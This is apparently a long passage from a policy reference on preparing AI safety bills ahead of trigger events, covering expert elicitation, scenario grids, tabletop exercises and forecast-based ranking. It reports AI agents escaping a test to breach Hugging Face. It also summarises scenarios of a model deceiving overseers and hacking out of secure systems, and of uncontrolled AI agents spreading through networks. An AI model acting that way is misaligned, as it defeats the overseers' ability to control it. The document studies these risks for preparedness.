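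A warning shot is by definition not a catastrophe, so anyone who doubts the danger can reply that nothing very bad happened. The developer can then fix the particular fault and say the matter is closed. The breach that OpenAI disclosed evidently did not convince Trump, who eight weeks later called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax.

Other campaigners think politicians could act without an accident once they understood that advanced AI threatened them personally. They point out that governments recognised the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one. But governments first responded by racing to build the bomb. Serious talks on international control began only after the United States had used it twice, and they failed.

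People who plan for policy windows answer that preparing for a shock is different from hoping for one. Whether policy changes through shocks or steady persuasion, most of the work is the same, since somebody has to explain the danger and win over legislators. The disagreement is over how to use the remaining time and money. Someone who expects sudden opportunities will keep some staff free for a crisis and finish bills that cannot pass yet. If policy changes through steady persuasion, that effort would have done more good in an ordinary campaign. Engineers can also learn from small accidents, as air crash investigators do, even if legislators do nothing.

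The AI safety laws enacted in 2026 came mainly from steady work, since work on both of California's September laws began before the breach. In Washington, the breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought attention and new proposals but no law. Coxon's warning affected legislators even though no one had been hurt, which is some evidence that it doesn't take a disaster to influence them.

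### Separating preparation from power and luck

It is hard to tell how much preparation helps, because the people who prepare are often powerful. The Justice Department had surveillance proposals ready in 2001, but a frightened Congress also wanted to help it. Four members of the Solarium commission sat in Congress and could introduce its drafts themselves. The department and the commission might each have obtained much of what they wanted with less preparation.

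It would be easier to judge whether preparation helps if groups recorded their bills before a shock. They could lodge dated copies with a university or archive, along with the events they expected to make each bill possible. Researchers could then follow all the bills, including those that never advanced. The copies could stay sealed for a few years so that opponents did not see them. No such record exists for the federal bills of 2026, and for some it isn't clear whether the text was written before the breach.

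Researchers could also compare places that had similar shocks but responded differently. Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest Chile and Japan, two rich countries with comparable disaster losses relative to their histories. Chile reported much more progress on disaster policy. If Chilean officials had plans ready and Japanese officials did not, that would suggest that preparation helps, although Japan may simply have had less left to improve. Researchers could do the same with American states, which all learned of the July breach at the same time. It would be useful to compare states with the same party in control and similar industries, only some of which already had an AI bill in committee.

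The wording of laws is another kind of evidence. When an act repeats unusual details from an earlier draft, the draft probably shaped it. The cyber reporting law, for example, repeated the commission's criteria for who must report. Such overlap shows where the text came from, but not whether a law would have passed without the draft. A prepared measure that passes after an unrelated shock is stronger evidence that preparation helps. If the MATCH Act becomes law, its supporters' readiness will explain its passage better than the Nvidia scandal, which had nothing to do with the companies the act would regulate.

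An advocacy group could test part of the process with an experiment. It could randomly choose half of a list of legislators' offices and give them a draft bill and a briefing. After the next shock, it could count how many offices in each half introduced or co-sponsored a similar bill. The low response to the survey of state legislators suggests that the list would have to be very long. The experiment would also measure only sponsorship, because whether a bill passes depends on the whole legislature.

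Luck is the hardest factor to rule out, because averaging it out takes many cases. For example, supporters of adding chip controls to the annual defence bill had a finished text in both 2025 and 2026, so preparation cannot explain why only the second attempt won over congressional leaders. Preparation may still have been necessary in 2026, but testing that would require a similar scandal in a year when nobody had a bill ready.

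## Collecting possible trigger events

No list of trigger events can be complete. Two of the events that moved Congress most in 2026, a researcher's resignation and a spying allegation, did not involve an AI system going wrong. A systematic method can still produce a better list than one person's guesses, which tend to resemble recent news.

People preparing for a policy window can first ask experts separately to suggest trigger events. They can then combine causes, targets and harms to find events the experts didn't suggest, and play out a few of the most important events in an exercise. Finally, they can check whether the law they want would help in any of these events. Each entry on the list needs only a few lines saying what happens, whom it harms, how soon the public learns that AI was involved, and which law might become possible.

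National risk registers, where many governments already list serious risks such as floods and pandemics, are a useful starting point. Chatham House suggests adding AI to these registers, partly because this could help officials define in advance the conditions that would activate emergency powers.

### Asking experts separately

In an ordinary meeting, the first or most senior speaker can influence what everyone else says. Structured expert elicitation reduces this influence by collecting people's answers before they hear one another's.

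Researchers at RAND developed the best-known version, the Delphi method, in the early 1950s. A facilitator sends each expert the same questions, and the experts answer alone. The facilitator then sends back an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may revise their answers. This usually takes two or three rounds. In an early test, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The highest estimate was 100 times the lowest in the first round, but only about twice the lowest in the final round. The test showed that the method can bring experts' estimates closer together, but nobody could check whether it made them more accurate.

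To build a list of trigger events, the facilitator first asks the experts an open question, such as which events in the next two years could persuade legislators to pass an AI law. The facilitator then merges duplicate answers and sends the full list back to the experts to assess.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer method that adds a discussion. Experts look into a question and privately estimate the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, so that they think about their uncertainty first. They then discuss why their estimates differ and make a second private estimate. The facilitator averages the second estimates, so the group doesn't have to agree.

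In the discussion, people often find that they were answering different questions. Suppose four experts think it very unlikely that an AI system will close a major port within a year, and a fifth thinks it fairly likely. The fifth may be counting attacks by criminals who used AI to write their software, while the others are counting only systems that acted alone. In that case, the list needs a separate entry for each kind of event.

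The evidence for IDEA is better than that for the early Delphi work because researchers have compared its estimates with what happened. In one Australian test, 76 people in eight groups made 14 forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and discussion improved them further. But the questions concerned measurable conditions in the near future, and reef experts have years of records to draw on, whereas experts on AI accidents have very few.

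### Combining causes, targets and harms

Morphological analysis is a way to find events that the experts missed. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s and used it to explore designs for jet engines. The analyst picks a few features that every case must have, lists the possible values of each, combines them in every possible way, and removes the combinations that make no sense.

A small grid for AI incidents might look like this. Each scenario takes one entry from each column.

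| Cause | Target | Harm | When the public learns of AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's agents leave a test | A technology company | Little or none | Within weeks |
| Criminals or a state misuse a model | Ports, power or hospitals | Large economic loss | After months |
| A system gives a wrong answer in ordinary use | Armed forces | Deaths | |

The grid contains 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. An incident confined to a technology company's computers is unlikely to kill anyone, so the analyst might remove the six combinations that pair this target with deaths, leaving 48.

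Analysts should remove only combinations that are close to impossible and leave judgements about attention for later. They should therefore keep the nine combinations in which an incident does little or no harm and AI's role comes out months later, even though few people seem likely to notice such incidents. A case from 2026 fits this description. The US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board, and the story reached the public in September. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, repeats a CNN source's claim that the close call "almost started a war".

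A group can shorten the list of 48 by merging events that call for the same law. Four entries might look like this:

| Event | Combination | Law it might support |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face (real) | Agents leave a test; technology company; limited harm; within weeks | A duty to notify organisations that a model has breached |
| A chatbot misidentifies a ship's cargo (real) | Wrong answer; armed forces; no harm; after months | Human checks before the military acts on a model's answer |
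| A gang uses a model to close a port (invented) | Misuse; port; large economic loss; after months | A duty to preserve evidence of AI's role in an attack |
| A hospital system recommends fatal doses (invented) | Wrong answer; hospital; deaths; within weeks | Independent tests before medical use |

The grid's columns list only causes that involve an AI system, so nobody could have used it to come up with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic or the Nvidia spying allegation. A second grid for leaks, resignations, elections and wars would fill part of the gap.

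The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used a similar method for *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Its staff chose six important uncertainties about AI and combined them into five contrasting futures. Even two possible values for each uncertainty would have given 64 combinations, so most of the work was choosing which combinations to develop. GO-Science left out any new action by the British government so that officials could add a policy to each future and see what changed.

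### From a scenario to a gap in the law

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, were early to apply this kind of planning to AI. For each of three emergencies, they described a plausible way it could unfold, then asked how the US government could detect, prevent or respond to it, and what was missing. The emergencies were an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

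In the first scenario, a company uses a new model to automate much of its research, which speeds up progress tenfold. Tests suggest that the model may soon be able to deceive the people overseeing it and hack its way out of the company's secure systems. The company keeps going because it fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to tell. Several recommendations follow from this, including a hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies, regular government interviews with employees, and auditors based inside the companies.

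Wasil and colleagues' escape scenario anticipated part of the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, but the escape they imagined threatened humanity. They described their scenarios as illustrations and warned that reality would never match one exactly.

An escape can therefore mean anything from an embarrassing fault to the end of humanity, and a list that treats them all as "loss of control" is of little use. In November 2025 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a scale to separate them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, took 12 scenarios from earlier research and scored each from 0 to 100 on two measures. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence covers how hard it is to stop the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

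- **Deviation** causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. It falls below the level of economic damage that US agencies use to identify national-level events.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but people can still do so.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The July breach would probably count as a deviation. Only the first two degrees matter for a list of trigger events, because nobody would be left to pass a law after the third. Stix and colleagues hope that clearer terms will prevent false alarms that make people dismiss the whole subject. An advocate who called the July breach a catastrophe would have risked that reaction. However, the scale measures harm rather than political effect, and its boundaries are deliberately inexact. Stix and colleagues also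 chose not to estimate how likely each scenario is.

### Playing out a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, participants must make decisions with incomplete information, which often exposes problems that are hard to see in a written scenario. RAND has built a standard format for exercises on AI crises and, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*, has run hundreds of simulations. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

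Each exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. A facilitator runs the meeting, and 10 to 16 players act as the president's senior national security advisers. The players receive intelligence reports about a crisis and discuss what to recommend, then repeat both steps after the situation changes.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario game played four times with different players. A massive cyberattack hits the United States, and the government cannot tell who is responsible. About a week later in the game, investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents spreading through computer networks around the world. Players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI agents, and some of these responses were incompatible. They asked for faster analysis of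 AI systems, backup systems for essential services, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines. Many doubted that the government could do the analysis without help from AI companies.

One cyberattack could require several entries on a list of trigger events, because the laws it makes possible depend on who people think caused it. The possible laws also depend on the kind of crisis. After a biological scenario, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) listed disease surveillance and better intelligence among the government's needs in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*.

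RAND's European branch, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila used the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 participants played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a company that the government had funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, and the governments lost the influence they had over the first developer.

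*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that participants spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and wanted to agree on a threshold beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. Officials also discussed how to use the attention and money that the crisis brought to build lasting institutions, which is in effect how to use a policy window.

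Shipping has been a popular subject because a disruption quickly affects many countries. In July 2026, Chatham House and AI Safety Asia, which works on AI governance in the region, held an exercise in Geneva about an AI-enabled disruption to shipping. In February 2026, AI Safety Asia co-hosted a discussion at a summit in India about three other cross-border crises: a fake video that damages diplomatic relations before anyone can check it, a cyberattack that spreads between countries, and an automated infrastructure system that operates in one country, is hosted in another and harms a third (AI Safety Asia, 2026).

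On 24 August 2026, the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council held a shipping exercise in Dalian, China, alongside a meeting of senior officials from the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC. About 40 people from governments, business, universities and think tanks took part. They worked in two groups over three rounds, and in each round every participant privately recorded how worried they were, how much economic damage they expected and how well they understood the cause. As in the Delphi method, this gave the organisers a record of individual opinions as well as what people said aloud.

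Luo and Miailhe (2026) report that concern and expected damage rose sharply from the second round, but participants did not understand the cause until late in the exercise. If governments behave the same way, a plan that starts only after investigators confirm the cause will start too late. Participants also had no agreed way to classify an AI incident and no established channel for contacting other governments.

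The grid above would have missed the cause in Dalian. Each system did what its operator wanted, but together they disrupted trade, without any attack on the ports or any malfunction. An analyst could add interactions between working systems as a fourth cause, which would increase the number of combinations from 54 to 72.

The findings of these exercises depend heavily on their design. Players who do not know who attacked them will ask for better attribution, and officials will face a conflict of interest if the scenario makes their government an investor in the dangerous model. The exercises are better at showing what people would need in a given crisis than which crises to expect.

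### Scenario scrutiny

A group with a list of events still needs to know whether its proposed law would help in any of them. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid development of very powerful AI, recommends a test it calls scenario scrutiny. The writer tries to describe, step by step, a plausible future in which the proposal makes the world better, and looks for the point where the story stops being plausible.

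The two most useful questions to ask about a scenario are what happens next and whether everyone in it is acting in their own interest, since a plan often fails because somebody has a good reason to get around it. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development in their story. They realised that each country would need a way to check that the other had stopped, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back to an earlier point in the story and added an urgent programme to develop it, and the exercise changed their priorities for the present.

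Suppose a group wants a law that only requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and it writes this scenario. Malicious software stops the cranes at two large ports, and the operators blame an ordinary criminal gang. A week later, investigators find that an AI agent wrote the software and adapted it to each port. The gang had downloaded a model and run it on its own computers, so the developer never saw what the agent was doing. No developer knows it has anything to report, so none files a report within the 15 days, and Congress holds hearings in the third week without any information from the law.

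The group could extend the duty to victims, so that port operators had to report attacks and preserve the software for experts to examine. Some operators might delay reporting for fear of lawsuits, so the group might add protection from liability, as Congress did in the 2022 cyber reporting law. Or the group could leave the bill as it was, which would help only with accidents inside AI companies, and look for another measure for the ports.

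The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a proposal can survive one scenario and still be bad. Modest measures can also do poorly on the test because they were never meant to solve the whole problem. For these, the project suggests finding a future in which the measure makes a difference and asking how implausible the story had to become. A measure that works only after several unlikely coincidences probably belongs near the bottom of the list.

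### Vivid stories, similar participants and missing probabilities

Detail makes a story easier to imagine, and people tend to judge easily imagined events as more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance both that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group's estimates were typically about three times as high, although relations could also have broken down without an invasion.

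A group can reduce this effect by assessing a one-line description of each event before anyone writes the story, and by writing several competing stories. The AI Futures Project writes multiple scenarios partly for this reason. In laboratory experiments in the 1990s, people who explained how one outcome might happen then thought it more likely, and the effect shrank when they also had to explain a different outcome. The participants were mostly students, though, not people with a policy to promote.

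Participants in these exercises also tend to have similar jobs and to have read the same things. The sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France raised the same main issues, and the two groups in Dalian asked for the same measures. The problems may be real, or officials with similar careers may notice similar things when given the same scenario. RAND tries to address this by keeping its exercises short enough to repeat with different audiences. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a full-day exercise that CIGI held with the Canadian government in 2025. Participants came from government, universities and business.

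The Great Barrier Reef test supports combining the opinions of varied people, but averaging removes only the mistakes that differ from person to person. If nobody in the group thinks of a resignation as a trigger event, collecting answers privately or adding similar people won't put it on the list. A preparer could invite people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, as well as trade unionists, insurers and former congressional staff. There is little direct evidence on how much this improves a list of political shocks.

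An exercise also cannot show how likely its scenario is. Repeating RAND's cyberattack exercise could reveal a great deal about how officials respond, but not the chance of such an attack. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither AI experts nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably, so strategists should also compare their options across several plausible futures. That is reasonable for choosing a policy that works in many circumstances, but a group that can draft only three bills still has to decide which events to draft them for.

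The usual remedy is to add numerical forecasts. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), recommends pairing scenario exercises with specific numerical forecasts, but does not test the combination. The best evidence for the forecasting half comes from tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015, in which thousands of volunteers predicted world events. Short training in probability and working in teams both made their forecasts more accurate. But most of the questions had answers within about a year, so the results are better evidence that people can estimate the chance of another breach by AI agents next year than the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade.

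## Ranking trigger events: a worked example

A group may have 30 trigger events on its list and enough staff to draft three bills. One way to choose is to multiply three estimates:

Score = chance of the event × chance that it opens a policy window × rise in the chance of a good law that preparation brings

This scoring rule is an illustration made up for this reference, not an established method.

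The first term is the chance that the event happens within a fixed period, two years in these examples. The second is the chance that a policy window opens if the event happens. A group needs a checkable test for whether a window opened, such as a committee vote on a relevant bill within 90 days. Without one, observers could reasonably disagree about whether the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face opened a window, since Congress introduced bills in response but passed no law.

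The third term is how much preparation raises the chance of a good law passing once a window is open. If the chance is 25 per cent with a prepared bill and 15 per cent without one, the term is 0.10. A law that would have passed anyway adds nothing to the score, however good it is.

### Three events

All the numbers in this table are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

| Event within two years | Chance of the event | Chance it opens a window | Rise from preparation | Score |
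|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents breach several companies | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| China blockades Taiwan | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| A long power or cloud outage, with AI's role in dispute | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |

Preparing for the breach raises the chance of a good law by 1.5 percentage points over the two years. If 67 groups each made a bet like this, about one would get a law it would otherwise have missed. Preparing may still be worth a few months of one person's time if the law would prevent serious harm.

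The outage is four times as likely as the blockade but scores less than half as much. Legislators who cannot tell whether AI caused a blackout have little reason to pass an AI law, and a prepared bill would not settle whether AI was the cause.

### Laws of different value and cost

The rule assumes that all three laws are equally valuable and take the same effort to prepare. To relax the first assumption, a group can multiply each score by the law's relative value. If the law it could pass after a blockade is worth three times as much as the law it could pass after a breach, the blockade's score rises to 0.012, which still leaves it in second place. At four times the value, the score is 0.016 and the blockade ranks first.

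The group can relax the second assumption by dividing each score by the weeks of staff time needed to prepare. Suppose the breach bill would take 12 weeks and the blockade measure only three, because somebody has already drafted most of it. The breach then scores 0.00125 per week and the blockade 0.00133. This works well for deciding how to spend the next few weeks. A group with a fixed amount of staff time for the year should compare whole sets of projects, because choosing the project with the best score per week may leave the group with time it cannot use.

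Preparation can also help stop a bad law. Suppose preparing for a blockade would also cut the chance of a harmful law by five percentage points, and that law would do as much damage as the good law would bring benefit. The third term then rises from 0.10 to 0.15, and the blockade's score rises from 0.004 to 0.006.

### How easily the ranking changes

If the chance of a blockade is 0.2 instead of 0.05, its score is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.016, and it overtakes the breach. The two events tie when the chance of a blockade is about 0.19, and nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell which event should rank first.

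The other terms matter just as much. If a breach has only an 8 per cent chance of opening a window, its score falls to 0.004, matching the blockade's original score. After the slow response to the July breach, 8 per cent is a plausible guess.

A group should therefore report ranges instead of single scores. In the next table, the low end of each range is the product of the terms' assumed low values, and the high end is the product of their assumed high values.

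| Event | Chance of the event | Chance it opens a window | Rise from preparation | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 0.3–0.7 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.0015–0.0525 |
| Blockade | 0.02–0.2 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.0006–0.027 |
| Outage | 0.1–0.3 | 0.2–0.6 | 0–0.05 | 0–0.009 |

All three ranges overlap. They are somewhat too wide, because a group is unlikely to be too optimistic, or too pessimistic, about every term at once. Even so, they do not support a firm order for the breach and the blockade. The group might prepare for both, or look for better evidence on the estimates that determine their order. The case for leaving the outage until last is stronger, because it outranks the others only when several estimates are far from their original values.

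### A bill that fits several events

A bill written for one event earns only that event's score, whereas a more general bill can earn something from each. Suppose a group drafts a duty to report serious AI incidents and preserve the evidence, whoever was running the system. It fits a breach slightly less well than a tailored bill, so the rise from preparation is 0.08 instead of 0.10. It might also be of some use in a blockade. Chinese military texts describe a blockade campaign that includes cyberattacks, according to von Sydow (2024), in *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, a review for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. With the original chances for the first two terms, the assumed scores are:

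- breach: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.012
- blockade: 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.002
- outage: 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.0016

The total is 0.0156, slightly more than the 0.015 for a bill tailored to the breach, the most likely event. Adding the scores overstates the total a little, because more than one event might happen and Congress needs to pass the law only once, but the error is negligible with numbers this small.

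The general bill may have a larger advantage in practice, because it could also be useful after an event that nobody listed. Suppose unlisted events, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, together had a 30 per cent chance of happening and a 20 per cent chance of opening a window if they did. If preparation then raised the chance of success by 0.05, these events would add another 0.003. The PATRIOT Act, for example, included surveillance proposals that their sponsors had first written in response to other threats.

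But a broader bill usually affects more businesses and so draws more opposition. The cyber reporting law was dropped from the 2021 defence bill over how many companies it covered. If breadth reduced the broader bill's rise after a breach to 0.07, its total for the three listed events would be 0.0141, and the tailored bill would be ahead again.

### Forecasts of a Taiwan blockade

Published forecasts could replace some of the assumed chances. One example is *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023), a question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' estimates. In November 2025, 90 forecasters gave a 40 per cent chance of one before 2030 and 70 per cent before 2035. If the risk is the same every year, 40 per cent over the four years to 2030 implies about 22 per cent over two.

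The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a now-closed crowd-forecasting programme, repeatedly asked whether China's armed forces would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. In December 2025, forecasters put the probability at 1 per cent, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. At a constant rate, that implies about 4 per cent over two years.

Within a few weeks of each other, two crowds gave forecasts close to 0.2 and 0.05, the two values that reverse the ranking above. RAND's question even covered more kinds of attack. Some of the gap may be due to timing, because the risk could be low now and higher later in the decade. The Jerusalem Post's *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say* reported in October 2026 that China might consider force more seriously from 2028 if Taiwan's governing party won a fourth term. In that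 case, 22 per cent is too high for the next two years.

Forecasts of an invasion are easier to find but are a poor substitute. In June 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a Chinese invasion by the end of 2027 at 15.5 per cent, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026). Von Sydow found that every study he reviewed considered an invasion less likely than a blockade. In July, Senator Tammy Duckworth made a similar prediction for 2028 and suggested that China could present a blockade as a maritime safety measure, according to Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026). Such a restriction could interrupt chip shipments without counting as "full-scale" on Metaculus, so a group worried about chips would have to write its own question.

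### Forecasts of AI incidents

The closest forecasts for AI incidents mostly concern events much more harmful than a breach of several companies. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median AI expert said 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, said 70 per cent. Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 16 to 18 per cent by 2031.

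The results of an MIT-led survey, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, seem far more alarming. Experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, over a period that Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives as five years. A single attack could fall under several of these risks, so they aren't independent. If they were, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 per cent. The survey's definition of catastrophe includes intangible harm, such as the collapse of privacy, as well as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Neither survey provides a usable number for a breach like the one in July.

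A forecast can depend heavily on the threshold. Around the start of 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* stood at 75 per cent for an event causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while Metaculus' forecast for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion was 25 per cent. Loose wording can also leave it unclear which events count. Readers of *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, which compares such questions, asked whether DeepSeek's effect on technology companies, on the order of $1 trillion, would count as a disaster. Two of the questions did not explicitly exclude it.

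For the outage, Metaculus forecasters in October 2025 gave a 9 per cent chance that a cyberattack targeting AI systems would cause a significant American blackout before 2028. The figure appears among the related questions on Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023). It doesn't cover cloud failures, accidents or a dispute over AI's role. A dispute is hard to turn into a forecasting question because somebody has to decide what counts as one.

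### Forecasting the political response

The second term requires forecasting what governments would do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50 per cent chance by 2030. In June, days after the survey closed, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them, but many legislators would probably have seen little difference between restricting a model before release and after it.

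State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* predicts that an AI-driven cyberattack will lead to an emergency debate at NATO or the United Nations, which combines an event and a response in one forecast. Forecasting the two separately is better for ranking, because a combined forecast of 5 per cent could mean a likely attack that governments would probably ignore or an unlikely one that would probably alarm them.

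Forecasters can use conditional questions to estimate how likely one event is if another happens. On Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*, 19 forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 10 per cent if China renounced force and 41 per cent if it did not. A group could similarly ask whether a congressional committee will vote on an AI safety bill within 90 days if AI agents breach at least three companies in 2027.

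This approach works less well for the third term. Forecasters could estimate the chance of a law passing with and without a prepared bill, but people tend to draft bills where legislators already want them. The gap between the two forecasts would partly reflect legislators' existing support rather than the effect of preparing.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Crowds have been right about several AI cyberattack questions, all of which resolved as "no". Metaculus users gave about a 1 per cent chance that an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025 (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). A question on whether an AI-enabled cyberattack attributed to a state actor would cause significant disruption closed in July 2026 at 4 per cent (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025).

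These results are weak evidence of skill, because answering zero each time would have scored slightly better. *An Algorithmic Approach to Forecasting Rare Violent Events* (2019) describes the same difficulty with school shootings. The chance that a given American public school has one in a given year is about 0.00017, so a prediction that none will happen is almost always correct but uninformative to the school.

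A fairer test uses questions with more varied outcomes. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent gives 0.25. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reports a score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI and rejects a critic's description of this as "near chance", though the score is only slightly better than chance.

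In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals did not beat simply assuming that nothing would change, but combining their forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship to their views on long-term risk, so a good record over two years is little help in deciding whom to believe about 2050.

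Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. Forecasts of AI incidents could be too low for the same reason. However, a more capable model does not necessarily cause more accidents, and the cyberattack forecasts above were not too low.

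Individual officials have made worse predictions about Taiwan. Von Sydow lists a former US national security adviser who warned in 2021 of an invasion within two years, then gave the same two-year warning in 2023. An American general wrote in a leaked memo that his "gut" told him the US and China would be at war in 2025. Liu (2026) makes the same complaint about the current "2027" countdown in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*.

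A group without a panel of forecasters might ask a language model for forecasts instead. Some papers claim that these models match superforecasters, but *AI Forecasting in 2026* argues that the claim is doubtful because the tests used questions that had already resolved, and the answers may have been in the information available to the models.

### The case against numbers for rare events

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues that forecasters have shown their value mainly on events with a probability between about 5 and 95 per cent. Below that range, the usual scores barely distinguish a careful forecaster from a careless one. If an event has a 1 per cent chance, the Brier scores of a forecaster who says 1 per cent and one who says 0 will differ on average by only 0.0001. The paper also warns that people may treat a low forecast as no risk, and that the most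 important possibilities may be ones nobody thought to ask about.

A very small probability estimate can also be unreliable because the analysis behind it may be flawed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains this using safety estimates for a particle collider. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of an event at 0.1 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the analysis is flawed, in which case the event has a 5 per cent chance. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, almost six times the original estimate, and most of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed.

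Using words instead of numbers does not solve these problems. In a survey that von Sydow cites, 52 per cent of 64 China experts thought it "likely" or "very likely" that China would use force short of invasion against Taiwan within ten years, but nobody can tell what probability they had in mind. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which studies how to predict mass atrocities, that replacing numbers with words or a few broad categories makes geopolitical forecasts less accurate. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman said the loss of accuracy was especially large for very rare events. Their evidence supports using numbers as long as the group is wary of the smallest ones. For events with a probability below a few per cent, it might rely more on scenarios and on bills that would be useful in several of them.

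The group should also record and date every estimate, then score all of them, including those for events that never happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that if people check forecasts only after a disaster, the person who always predicts calamity will look best. Without a full record, colleagues would remember after a blockade who had said 90 per cent and forget that person's other warnings.

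## Writing bills, treaties and emergency powers before the event

A group that has chosen its two or three events needs a bill or treaty that somebody could introduce within days of one happening, or a law that already gives the government emergency powers by then. Nobody knows how long it will be before the text is used, and AI changes quickly, so much of the drafter's work is keeping the text current.

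### What a prepared bill has to settle

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, suggest that drafters first decide which harm they want to prevent and who is best placed to prevent it. They list seven kinds of actor, from chip manufacturers to end users, and warn that rules aimed at actors early in that chain are less precise. The bill then needs at least seven parts.

| Part | What the drafter decides | How it can go wrong |
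|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Which systems and events the law covers | A law about language models misses a new kind of AI |
| Threshold | How large a developer or incident must be | Cheaper training lets dangerous models slip under it |
| Agency | Who receives reports and writes detailed rules | Two bills of July 2026 chose different departments |
| Duties | Who must do what, and by when | The 2020 cyber reporting draft had no separate duty to report ransom payments |
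| Penalties | What happens to those who disobey | The same draft had none |
| Funding | Who pays for the staff | The US cybersecurity agency lost nearly a third of its staff while writing its reporting rule |
| Expiry date | When the law lapses unless renewed | The 2001 authorisation of military force had none |

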